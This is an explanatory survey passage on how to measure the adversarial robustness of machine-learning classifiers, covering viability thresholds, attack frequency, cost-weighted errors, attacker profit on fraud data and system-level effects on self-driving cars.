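Measuring robustness by expected outcomes requires choosing the performance threshold at which a system is worth using and the attacks to average over. By default, expected viable performance bases the threshold on the number of categories and treats all perturbation sizes as equally likely. These defaults are easy to apply, but they don't reflect what the system is for or who might attack it.

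### A default threshold based on chance

For testers who have no cost figures to set a threshold from, McCoppin and colleagues offer a formula. With C for the number of categories, it is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{C} + d \times \frac{\sqrt{C-1}}{C}$$

The first term is the accuracy of random guessing when all categories are equally common. The fraction after d is the standard deviation of a single guess, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The factor d is Cohen's d, a difference expressed as a number of standard deviations, which McCoppin and colleagues set to 0.5. For ten categories, guessing is right 10% of the time and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the threshold is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, or 25%.

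| Categories | Default threshold (d = 0.5) | d needed for a 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 40% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 25% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 6% | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 30 |

The threshold falls as categories are added because guessing gets harder, so a given accuracy is better evidence that the model has learned something, but this does not make the model more useful. At the default threshold, a model that sorts single digits into ten categories misreads three out of four, and a model with 1,000 categories mislabels more than 98% of pictures. Raising d does not solve the problem because no single value of d sets the threshold at 95% for every number of categories, as the last column shows.

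The formula also assumes that categories are equally common. If 1% of card payments are fraudulent, a program that approves every payment is 99% accurate, which is above the 75% default for two categories, even though it catches no fraud.

A threshold based on costs does not depend on the number of categories. If each correct answer saves b and each error costs c, the system pays for itself when its accuracy exceeds c/(b + c). A 95% threshold for the mail sorter means that a misread address costs 19 times as much as a correct reading saves. If it cost only three times as much, the threshold would be 75%. (Errors that differ in cost need separate weights.)

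In their main comparisons, McCoppin and colleagues set thresholds above the defaults. They used 50% for ImageNet, where the default formula gives 1.7%, and 70% for one CIFAR-10 comparison, where it gives 25%. With a 25% threshold, model A has an EVP of 0.30 and model B has one of at least 0.70, even though B is useless for a job that needs 92% accuracy. The default works better as a minimum, to rule out models that barely improve on guessing.

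### Soft thresholds

The abrupt drop to zero at the threshold matters little when the performance curve is steep, because a small error in accuracy barely moves the point where the curve crosses the threshold. It matters more when the curve is flat. If one model's accuracy levels off at 70.1% between sizes 0.25 and 1, and another's at 69.9%, a 70% threshold means that stretch adds 0.53 to the first model's EVP and nothing to the second's.

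McCoppin and colleagues gave no formula for a soft threshold. A simple version uses a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiplies accuracy by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 between them:

$$f(\varepsilon) = a(\varepsilon)\,w(a(\varepsilon)), \qquad w(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \le l \\ \dfrac{a-l}{u-l} & \text{if } l < a < u \\ 1 & \text{if } a \ge u \end{cases}$$

With limits of 65% and 75%, the two flat stretches have weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and they add 0.27 and 0.26 to the scores. Models A and B still score about 0.15 and 0.43, because both curves pass through this range fairly quickly.

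If the owner thinks the break-even accuracy is equally likely to lie anywhere between l and u, then w(a) is the probability that a model with accuracy a is worth using, and the soft score is the average of the ordinary EVPs over that range of thresholds. The owner can therefore take l and u from the lowest and highest plausible cost estimates. However, the tester has to choose two numbers instead of one, which gives them more room to favour a particular model.

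### Averaging over sizes that an attacker chooses

Within each perturbation size, EVP uses the worst alteration that the tester's attack can find. Across sizes it takes an average, as if size were a matter of chance. The objection to this runs as follows:

1. An attacker chooses the size of a perturbation as well as its pattern.
2. Accuracy under attack never rises with size, so the attacker does best with the largest size available.
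3. Real attacks will therefore cluster near the attackers' limits instead of spreading evenly from zero upwards.
4. Attackers also adapt to the model. To cause errors half the time, they need a size of about 0.32 against model A but 0.90 against model B.
5. No single distribution of sizes therefore describes the attacks on both models, and an average over a fixed distribution is not the expected performance of either.

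An attacker may choose a smaller perturbation because larger ones are easier to notice, but the choice is still not random.

The distribution is better understood as the tester's uncertainty about the largest change the attacker can make. For each possible limit, the tester assumes the attacker does as much damage as possible, then averages over the limits, so it is consistent to combine a worst case with an average. But what counts as "equally likely" still depends on the scale used to measure size. If squared sizes are equally likely instead, three quarters of the probability falls in the upper half of the range. A uniform distribution also gives no weight to unaltered inputs, which are most of what many systems receive.

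The tester could avoid the problem by scoring only the worst case at the largest plausible attack size. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020), a text on theoretical computer science, gives the main argument for this approach, which is that a good guarantee spares users from working out which inputs matter for them. If someone proved that B was at least 70% accurate at the largest size any attacker could use, a buyer with a 70% threshold could be sure that B was viable without knowing anything else about attackers.

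However, good guarantees are often unavailable. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports robustness near 0% for most of the deterministic defences it tested, under white-box attacks adapted to each defence. It adds that the defences may still have practical value. Worst-case scores cannot help a buyer choose between options that all score close to zero. They also don't reflect how often attacks happen.

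### How often attacks happen

Suppose attackers alter a share q of all inputs and leave the rest alone. The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) gives a rule for deciding whether a hardened model is worth having. Its cost is the performance it loses on unaltered inputs, and its benefit is the performance it gains on altered ones. Hardening pays if

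$$q \times \text{benefit} > (1-q) \times \text{cost}$$

Suppose attacks have size 0.5 and any accuracy below a threshold of 70% counts as zero. On unaltered inputs, model A is 95% accurate and model B is 90% accurate, so choosing B lowers accuracy by five percentage points. Under attack, B is 72% accurate, while A's accuracy of 25% counts as zero. If q is the probability of an attack, B is therefore better when 0.72q > 0.05(1 − q), or when q exceeds 0.05/0.77, about 6.5%.

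The answer changes with the size of the attacks:

| Attack size | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | B is better when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 87% | 46% |
| 0.25 | 60% (counts as 0) | 82% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 25% (counts as 0) | 72% | 6.5% |
| 0.75 | 8% (counts as 0) | 58% (counts as 0) | never |

At attack size 0.1 both models still work, so B gains little. At 0.75 both have failed, and only unaltered inputs count. B has a large advantage only at sizes between about 0.18, where A drops below the threshold, and 0.54, where B does.

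In these figures, the threshold applies to altered inputs alone. That makes sense if attacks come in episodes, for example if every input is altered on one day in fifteen and the owner of A has to switch it off that day. If altered inputs are scattered among ordinary ones, the owner sees only overall accuracy, which for A stays above 70% until q reaches about 36%. A's 25% accuracy under attack then has some value, so B's benefit shrinks from 72 points to 47 and the break-even share rises to 9.6%. Anyone who reports a break-even share therefore has to state which case it applies to.

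Often nobody knows q. The Software Engineering Institute advises users to show the result for a range of values of q or average over them. As long as neither model's status changes within the range, only the average q matters. A buyer who thinks 1% and 20% are equally likely can use 10.5%, and should choose B in both of the cases above.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a comparison of this kind for real networks from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which introduced a defence that trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and its altered version. The defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A third network, whose performance on both altered and unaltered images was between that of the defended and undefended networks, was not the best choice at any frequency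 of attack.

The 7.1% figure depended on the test's ten-step attack. A few months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) used a stronger targeted attack and cut the defended network's accuracy to 0.6%. A weak attack exaggerates the benefit of the defence, so a break-even share based on one is too low.

A hard threshold can make this error much worse. If a stronger attack lowered B's accuracy at size 0.5 from 72% to 69%, B would fall below the threshold, and the answer would change from "when q exceeds 6.5%" to "never". With the soft threshold between 65% and 75%, the same drop in accuracy would raise the break-even share from 9% to 15%.

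### Attackers who ignore perturbation size

Gilmer and colleagues also question whether perturbation size is relevant to security at all. They classify attackers by what they have to preserve, and look for a realistic example of each kind:

| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change nobody can distinguish from the original | No convincing example found |
| Preserve the content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
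| Avoid looking suspicious | Getting a banned person past face recognition while guards watch |
| Deliver a particular kind of content | Spam or working malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Viewers of a pirated boxing match will accept a cropped picture, and a spammer can compose an image from scratch. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

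In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake. Model A makes a mistake on one unaltered input in 20 and model B on one in 10, so the attacker needs 20 attempts on average against A and 10 against B. B is therefore twice as vulnerable as A to this attack, even though it is nearly three times as robust by EVP at a 70% threshold.

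They also tested an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry's group that had resisted many attempts to break it within its perturbation limit. When they allowed any change to the background of a digit, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also caused errors, with a median of six attempts needed to find one.

A performance curve does not cover such attacks, but a tester can still calculate expected performance by averaging over kinds of attack instead of sizes:

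$$R_\tau = \sum_k p_k\, f_\tau(a_k)$$

Here a_k is accuracy under the k-th kind of attack, counting unaltered inputs as one kind, p_k is the share of inputs it affects, and f_τ sets accuracy below the threshold to zero as before. The Software Engineering Institute likewise suggests weighting the average by how likely or important each manipulation is. With several kinds of attack, the tester has to estimate several shares instead of one, and an attack missing from the list has no effect on the score.

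Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagrees with part of it. The other authors argue that a model that makes errors on a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that volume is mostly irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily and repeat them. The one-step attack behind the panda example produces only one altered image for each original, a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet it fools most undefended networks. He also thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

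### Measures between the average and the worst case

A different compromise keeps a fixed set of permitted alterations and changes how much weight the worst ones get. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use the formula

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[L(x+\delta,\,y)^{k}\right]\right)^{1/k}$$

where δ is a random alteration, L is the loss and k sets the emphasis on bad outcomes. (They write q for k, but it has nothing to do with attack frequency.) With k = 1 the result is the average loss, and as k grows it approaches the largest loss. Suppose 99 of 100 equally likely alterations give a loss of 0.1 and one gives a loss of 10. The result is 0.2 for k = 1, 6.3 for k = 10 and 9.5 for k = 100.

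They measured three CIFAR-10 networks over alterations up to 0.03 in L-infinity distance. Lower losses are better:

| Training | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Worst case found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 18.1 |
| With random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 14.2 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.4 |

Training with random noise gives the best result for k = 1 and k = 10, and adversarial training is best from k = 100 upwards. The ranking depends on k much as an EVP ranking depends on the viability threshold. The owner of a mail sorter can work out the viability threshold from costs, but nothing about the sorter indicates whether k should be 10 or 100.

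Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, criticise the formula for this reason and propose a tolerance ρ instead. A model fails on an image if more than a share ρ of random alterations make it err:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\left[h(x+\delta) \ne y\right] > \rho$$

where h(x + δ) is the model's answer. With ρ = 1%, the model has to be right for at least 99% of alterations. They argue that adversarial training sacrifices ordinary accuracy to guard against a few rare alterations. At this tolerance, their own training method beat the alternatives on CIFAR-10 by six percentage points. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, later found geometric flaws in the original formulation and proposed a corrected one.

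The tolerance is hard to justify against an attacker. If one alteration in 1,000 changes the label, the image passes at ρ = 1%, but an attacker using gradient search may find that alteration every time. Goodfellow's point about volume applies here. This family of measures, called probabilistic robustness, is better suited to accidental disturbances, which aren't aimed at a model's weak points.

*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) shows that a worst-case measure, the distance to the nearest adversarial input, is not a valid measure of robustness to accidental disturbances. The paper instead models the disturbances likely in a given application, such as fog prediction at an airport, and estimates the chance that one changes the model's prediction. This method relies on random sampling, so it suits only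 models with few input values.

The distinction between worst-case and probabilistic robustness may matter less for choosing a training method than it seems. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models trained on seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved both kinds of robustness more than methods designed for probabilistic robustness did. But those methods kept higher accuracy on unaltered inputs, so the choice still depends on how often attacks or disturbances occur.

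*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a deliberately cautious estimate for cases where nobody knows the distribution of disturbances. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, discusses how hard it is to turn such estimates for a model into safety claims about a whole system.

### Predicting what attackers will do

Adversarial risk analysis tries to derive the distribution of attacks from the attacker's decision. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, present it as an alternative to game theory, which usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. They consider this assumption unrealistic in security, where attackers conceal their aims and beliefs.

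The defender describes the attacker's options, then assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want and believe. For each possible defence d, a computer repeatedly draws a set of aims and beliefs at random and finds the best attack for an attacker who holds them. The frequency of each attack a gives p(a | d), the defender's probability of facing a after choosing d. The defender then picks the defence with the highest expected utility.

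This answers the objection that no single distribution fits both models, because the distribution now changes with the defence. In an invented example, a share s of inputs comes from people who might attack at size 0.5. Each gains 1 from an error and gives up an amount to attack that the defender thinks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Attacks cause errors 75% of the time against A and 28% against B, so 75% of these people attack A and 28% attack B. With the 70% threshold, B is better once s exceeds about 7.6%. At that point, attackers alter 5.7% of A's inputs and 2.1% of B's. The earlier break-even share of 6.5% was slightly too high for this case because it ignored the attackers whom B deters.

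The method also accounts for which inputs an attacker has reason to alter. Rios Insua and colleagues describe a spam filter attacked by spammers who add one word typical of legitimate email. The filter missed 19% of spam before the attack and 50% after it. Its error rate on legitimate messages did not change, because the spammers had no reason to alter those.

The main difficulty is finding the probabilities. When neither side sees the other's choice, the defender has to estimate what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues stop at the level where the defender has no more information and use a distribution that represents ignorance. The result can depend on which level that is.

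*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) trains networks against a probability distribution over alterations instead of the single worst one. It shows that standard adversarial training is the limiting case in which the distribution shrinks to one point. On MNIST, under a multi-step PGD attack of L2 size 2, a network trained on a mixture of random attacks was 70% accurate, one trained on single-step attacks with added noise was 67% accurate, and one trained with the paper's version of conventional adversarial training was 14% accurate.

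That baseline was weak because it also used single-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues had already found that training on such attacks can leave a network with no resistance to PGD. The experiment shows that random noise helps single-step training, but not that it beats training with a strong attack. The other tests used two small tabular datasets, one on wine quality and one on the energy efficiency of buildings.

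Even with better evidence, two testers with different beliefs about attackers would give the same model different scores. They can make their results comparable by publishing the performance curve and the break-even attack shares, so that each buyer can apply an estimate of the threat their own system faces.

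## Weighing errors by harm and attacks by profit

Robust accuracy weights every error equally, so a missed tumour lowers the score by the same amount as a false alarm. Some metrics instead weight each error by the harm it causes, and others count an attack only if the attacker would profit from it.

### Errors of unequal cost

Suppose two classifiers that look for tumours each err on 20% of attacked scans. A missed cancer does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. The first classifier misses a cancer on 2% of scans and raises a false alarm on 18%, so its average harm is 0.02 × 100 + 0.18 × 1 = 2.18 units per scan. The second makes each kind of error on 10% of scans, so its average harm is 10.1 units. Both have a robust accuracy of 80%, but the second does more than four times as much harm.

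This result also depends on how common cancer is. If half of the test scans show cancer, the first classifier misses 4% of cancers and raises an alarm on 36% of healthy scans, while the second gets 20% of each wrong. In a screening programme where 1% of scans show cancer, their costs per attacked scan would be 0.396 and 0.398, practically a tie. If cancer were any rarer, the second would be better. A tester therefore has to measure the error rate for each true class separately and weight it by how often the system will meet that class. (How often attacks happen needs an estimate of its own.)

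With more than two classes, the tester also has to run a separate targeted attack for each harmful error, because an untargeted attack may find only a harmless one.

### The cost matrix

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) records the harm of each error in a cost matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each label the model can give. The entry C_jk is the harm done when an attacker makes the model label an example of class j as class k, and it is zero if that error does not matter.

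When the cost matrix contains only zeros and ones, **cost-sensitive robust error** is measured on the examples whose class has at least one costly error. It is the share of these examples for which no proof rules out every costly error up to a given perturbation size. An example without a proof counts as an error even if no attack on it exists, so the score is an upper bound on the true error rate.

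The proof relies on a number J_k(x), a guaranteed minimum for the correct class's lead over class k after any permitted change to the input x. If J_k(x) is zero or more, no permitted change can make the model prefer class k. Training uses the same number. To the ordinary loss on unaltered images, Zhang and Evans add a penalty for each image x of class y, multiplied by an adjustable weight:

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{k} C_{yk}\,e^{-J_k(x)}\Big)$$

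If only one error has a nonzero cost and that cost is 1, the penalty is 0.13 when the guaranteed lead is 2 and 2.13 when it is −2. If the cost is 10, the penalties are 0.86 and 4.32. Errors with a cost of zero add nothing to the sum, so the penalty does nothing to prevent them.

Zhang and Evans compared this method with training that resists all errors equally. They allowed perturbations up to 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, both in L-infinity distance. The table shows cost-sensitive robust error for several choices of costly error:

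| Costly errors | Training against all errors | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST: 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST: any odd digit misread | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10: frog labelled as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: dog labelled as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% |
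| CIFAR-10: animal labelled as vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |

Accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same on MNIST and improved on CIFAR-10. Robustness improves most when few kinds of error matter. When only "4 read as 9" matters, robust error falls by 90%, but when half of all possible errors matter, as with the odd digits, it falls by less than a third. Zhang and Evans explain that training against all errors uses much of a network's capacity on errors that don't matter.

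For costs other than zero and one, the **robust cost** adds up the costs of all the errors that no proof rules out for an image, then averages these totals over images. In one test, loosely based on cheque forgery, the attacker gains by making a digit look like a larger one, and the cost is the square of the difference between the two digits. Cost-sensitive training lowered the robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947.

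Robust cost can greatly exceed the loss from a real attack. An image of a zero that no proof protects adds 1 + 4 + 9 + … + 81 = 285 to the total, but a forger can turn it into only one other digit, so the loss is at most 81. Counting only the largest unprotected cost for each image would avoid this.

Weighting errors by cost does not by itself protect against attacks. In a variant of the forgery test, Zhang and Evans trained a network on unaltered images with the cost matrix but without the robustness penalty. The cost of its ordinary mistakes fell from 0.054 to 0.016, but its robust cost stayed at 85.197, the highest value possible on this test set. The method therefore ruled out no costly errors for either network, though the two might still differ in how easily a real attacker could fool them.

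The method of Zhang and Evans works only for small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extend the idea to larger ones. They replace the runner-up in the formula for the certified radius with the most frequent costly answer. Suppose the noise strength is 0.5, and the model gives the correct answer 70% of the time, a harmless wrong answer 25% and a costly one 5%. The ordinary radius is 0.30, and the radius for costly errors is 0.54.

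The training method was tested on photographs of skin lesions, with a missed malignancy weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm. It gave 34.4% of sensitive cases a certified radius above 0.5, compared with 21.7% for the best alternative. But even without an attack, the network recognised only 41.3% of malignant lesions, although its overall accuracy was 83.2%. A clinic would still need a viability threshold, because the system with the lowest robust cost may not be good enough to use.

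### Attacks that pay

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure attacks in money. They study tabular data, meaning records with named fields, such as a payment's amount and the device that sent it. Perturbation size means little for such records because nobody can say whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a larger change than adding a dollar to the amount. But an attacker knows roughly what each change costs.

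Let c(x, x′) be the cost of turning record x into x′, normally the sum of the costs of changing each field. A **cost-bounded adversary** makes any change that flips the model's decision, provided its cost is within a fixed budget. A **utility-bounded adversary** attacks only if the profit reaches a minimum τ:

$$u = g(x') - c(x,x') \ge \tau$$

Here g(x′) is what the attacker gains if the altered record gets through. If the alterations do not change the gain, this adversary effectively has a separate budget of g(x) − τ for each record.

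For IEEE-CIS, a public collection of about 600,000 online payments, Kireev and colleagues put the cost of faking the device type at $0.10, changing the email domain at $0.20 and changing the type of payment card at $20. The attacker's gain is the amount of the payment. Suppose a fraudulent payment gets through only if the attacker changes both the card type and the email domain, which costs $20.20. The attacker would make $179.80 on a $200 payment. A cost-bounded adversary with a $30 budget would also disguise a $15 payment, losing $5.20, while a utility-bounded adversary with a minimum profit of zero would not. If disguising a $2,000 payment cost $50, only the utility-bounded adversary would attack.

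Kireev and colleagues search for attacks by trying every permitted change to a single field, keeping the one that moves the model's score furthest per dollar, and repeating. Against one type of neural network, the attacks cost on average only 3% more than the cheapest ones possible. The search needs thousands of model runs per record, which is too slow for adversarial training. For training, they let categories take fractional values, such as a device that is partly Android and partly iPhone, so they can use PGD. After each step, they bring the record back within a cost limit instead of a distance limit. To train against a cost-bounded adversary, they use the same limit for every record. For a utility-bounded adversary, the limit is g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative, so valuable records get more protection.

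Nearly every attack on an undefended neural network succeeded on the payments data, with an average profit of $125. Training with a uniform limit made these attacks less profitable. The same method gave little protection against utility-bounded attackers on HomeCredit, a collection of about 300,000 loan applications, and a uniform limit of $4,000 could increase their profit. Training with a separate limit for each record reduced both the success rate and the profit on both datasets. It also gave some protection against cost-bounded attackers, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the defender doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect.

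A defence can do well on attack success rate but badly on attackers' profit. In an invented example, 90 of 100 attempted frauds are worth $100 each and the other 10 are worth $5,000 each. A defence that stops 80 of the small frauds and none of the large ones has an attack success rate of 20% and lets through $51,000. A defence that stops nine of the large frauds and none of the small ones has an attack success rate of 91% but lets through only $14,000.

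Kireev and colleagues also tested the simple defence of deleting every field the attacker can change:

| Task | Accuracy with all fields | Accuracy without changeable fields |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Detecting payment fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Predicting loan defaults | 68.0% | 55.6% |

For Twitter bots, deletion reduced accuracy so little that adversarial training offered no improvement over it. For payments, adversarial training with a uniform limit of $30 reduced accuracy so much that deletion was the better choice. For loans, deletion left a model only slightly better than guessing, so there is more reason to use adversarial training.

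The dollar figures are rough. For loans, the gain is the full amount of the credit, as if the borrower never repaid it. This helps explain average profits of $400,000 to $600,000 per attack. The costs come from darknet prices and assumptions, such as the assumption that raising one's income by $1 costs $1.

### Recent tests on financial data

Few later studies measure profit. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) checked 53 studies for eight practical considerations, including computing time and whether the altered records look plausible, but not attacker profit. They do describe a 2020 attack, on a credit-scoring system, that takes the attacker's overdraft gains into account.

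Recent work has paid more attention to whether an attacker could submit the altered record. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) require a loan's instalments to match its amount, interest rate and term. They also assume that a borrower can change the loan amount but not credit bureau records. When they ignored these rules during the attack and discarded impossible records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained per run. When they applied the rules from the start, an average of 2,832.3 succeeded. A tester who used the first method could easily mistake the model for a safe one.

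On the IEEE-CIS payments, restricting the attacker to fields that a customer controls cut the number of successful attacks from 93.7 to 4.3. Adversarial training was the best defence for neural networks on all three datasets with such restrictions. The attacker's budget was still measured as a distance, and Zeng and colleagues say that future work should replace or supplement it with budgets based on money and profit.

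*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gives less weight to attacks that alter a record too much. An attack counts in full up to a threshold distance from the original record, and its weight falls to a tenth at twice that distance. A new card type and a new device type add the same amount to the distance, although Kireev and colleagues estimate that one costs 200 times as much as the other.

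*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) measures the lender's losses instead of the attacker's profit. Small changes to loan applicants' data raised the expected loss by about 5%. The expected loss on a loan is the probability of default times the amount owed times the share the lender would not recover. The study is by a single independent researcher and does not consider whether the attacks would be worth their cost.

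### Time to bypass and response time

Makers of spam filters and malware scanners expect attackers to get past their models eventually, so they retrain every week or month. In 2022 the AI Village, a community of security researchers who study attacks on AI, sent NIST, the US standards agency, comments on its draft risk management framework. The comments, *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs*, recommend managing such models by two measures. **Time to bypass** is how long a deployed model lasts before attackers find a way past it. **Response time** is how long the maker takes to act once someone reports a problem. The AI Village wanted the framework to recommend a guaranteed response time.

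The longer a model takes to bypass, the more likely it is that scheduled retraining comes first. If it doesn't, the harm depends on how fast the maker can repair the model. Suppose attackers take 60 days on average to bypass one scanner, and its maker takes 30 days to fix it. Attackers can then get through for 30 days in every 90, or a third of the time. Another scanner lasts only 20 days, but its maker fixes it in two, so attackers can get through 9% of the time. The first scanner would do better in a test before release, even though the second gives better protection.

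A guarantee that starts when someone reports a bypass does not cover the time before anyone notices it. According to the comments, the amount of malware a model misses rises sharply a few months after release, which indicates that a bypass is already widespread. If nobody noticed the bypass of the second scanner for 20 days, attackers could get through for 22 days in every 42, or 52% of the time.

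The comments also say that a malware model needs 99.99% accuracy before it can be deployed, because false alarms otherwise overwhelm the analysts who check them. On a million harmless files a day, an error rate of 0.01% produces 100 false alarms, and 0.1% produces 1,000. If the viability threshold is 99.99%, a model that loses a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy through adversarial training has an EVP of zero.

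The AI Village goes further and argues that such training can shorten the time to bypass, and that nearly all security data scientists have rejected it as counterproductive, but it gives no measurements to support either claim. The favourable results in *FraudBench* don't settle the question either, because they come from attacks within a fixed distance, not from attackers who keep trying for months.

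### Whose costs count

Zhang and Evans define the entries of the cost matrix as potential harm to whoever deploys the model. This can leave out most of the harm. Suppose a missed fraud costs a bank $200. Wrongly blocking a payment costs the bank $2 in customer service, but costs the customer $50. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the cheapest rule is to block a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds

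$$\frac{\text{cost of a wrong block}}{\text{cost of a wrong block} + \text{cost of a missed fraud}}$$

If the bank counts only its own costs, it should block any payment with more than a 1% chance of being fraudulent (2/202). If it also counts the customer's costs, the cut-off rises to 21% (52/252). An attacker who deliberately triggers false alarms would do serious harm if the customer's costs are counted, but hardly any if they are not.

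The bank could include its customers' losses in the matrix, but some harms are hard to express this way. Each entry is a single number for all errors of one type, so a blocked payment for a cinema ticket counts the same as one for urgent medicine. Setting a separate cost for each record, as Kireev and colleagues do with gains, would solve this, but the bank rarely knows what a payment is for.

A matrix also adds errors without regard to who suffers them. A hundred wrong refusals add the same amount to the matrix's total whether they fall on people across a country or all on one minority. This matters particularly for adversarial training. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) cites earlier work in which such training widened the gaps in accuracy and robustness between classes, and could increase a measure of unfairness between groups of people in census data.

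Testers need to estimate each attack's harm to third parties separately from the attacker's profit, because the two can be very different. The AI Village gives the example of malware that gets past a scanner and locks a hospital's computers for ransom. The attacker gains at most the ransom, but patients may die. Profit is still useful for predicting which attacks will happen.

### When the estimates are wrong

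A wrong estimate of harm matters only if it changes a decision. In the tumour example, the first classifier is better than the second whenever a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm, so the exact ratio doesn't affect the choice between them. It can matter with a third classifier that misses a cancer on 1% of attacked scans and raises a false alarm on 40%. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the third classifier's average harm is 1.4 per scan, lower than the first's 2.18. The first is better if the ratio is below 22. A hospital that is sure the ratio is at least 50 can choose the third without knowing the exact ratio.

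Simple mistakes in applying the costs can be more serious. Baviskar's formula for the best cut-off has the two costs the wrong way round. With the bank's own costs, it would block only payments that were more than 99% likely to be fraudulent. (The study's software finds the cut-off by trial instead, so the mistake need not affect its results.)

Estimates of the attacker's costs are harder to check. In one set of experiments, attackers with a budget of $1,000 made large profits when the training had assumed a budget of $10. Kireev and colleagues, who ran the experiments, call the need for such estimates the main limitation of their work. They suggest that the defender find a lower bound on the attacker's costs, since a model that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs.

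That advice works against fraudsters but can fail when honest people also respond to the model. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies decisions such as loan approvals, where applicants change their data to get a better result. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 600. It believes that anyone can easily add 100 points, so it sets the cut-off at 700 to keep out unqualified applicants. If adding points is actually hard, qualified applicants with 650 points do not raise their scores, and the bank wrongly refuses them.

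Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that, in the worst case, any error in the relative costs of changing different fields can ruin a classifier. For any two different sets of relative costs, they construct a population for which some classifier is perfect under the first set, but every such classifier is no better than a coin toss under the second. They chose the population to produce this failure, and the proof covers only linear classifiers, which add up weighted fields. However, they also find large losses for ordinary bell-shaped data with many fields, especially when the error is in the costs of fields that are cheap to change.

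Their remedy is to choose a range of plausible costs and train the classifier to do as well as possible under the worst costs in that range. The range has to include the true costs but be no wider than necessary, because a classifier trained for very unlikely costs may perform worse under the true ones.

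## When a fooled model does and does not make a vehicle fail

A fraud filter's mistake leads directly to a loss, but a car can miss a stop sign in one camera image and still stop at the line. A tester therefore has to measure a system-level outcome, meaning what the whole vehicle does, to find out whether an attack makes a car dangerous. Safety law also mainly concerns this outcome. Several research groups have measured the effects of the same attacks on a car's detector and on its driving, and the two often don't match.

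### From detection to braking

A conventional self-driving car runs a chain of programs. A detector looks for signs, vehicles and people in each camera image. A tracker links detections from successive images into a list of objects. A predictor estimates where other road users will go, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller steers and brakes.

Tracking often removes an error that occurs in one image. Suppose a tracker adds an object after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row. If an attack hides a stop sign in 60% of images, independently each time, the chance that it hides the sign in the next six images is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If it hides the sign in 90% of images, the chance is 53%. Some trackers wait for 40 misses, and the 90% attack has a 1.5% chance of hiding the sign in the next 40 images.

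Later steps can also make an error worse. In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how this happens. If an attacker makes the car detect a moving vehicle that does not exist, the predictor may forecast that the vehicle will enter the car's path, and the planner then brakes hard.

For a stop sign, timing matters as much as the number of errors. A car moving at speed v that can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of

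$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

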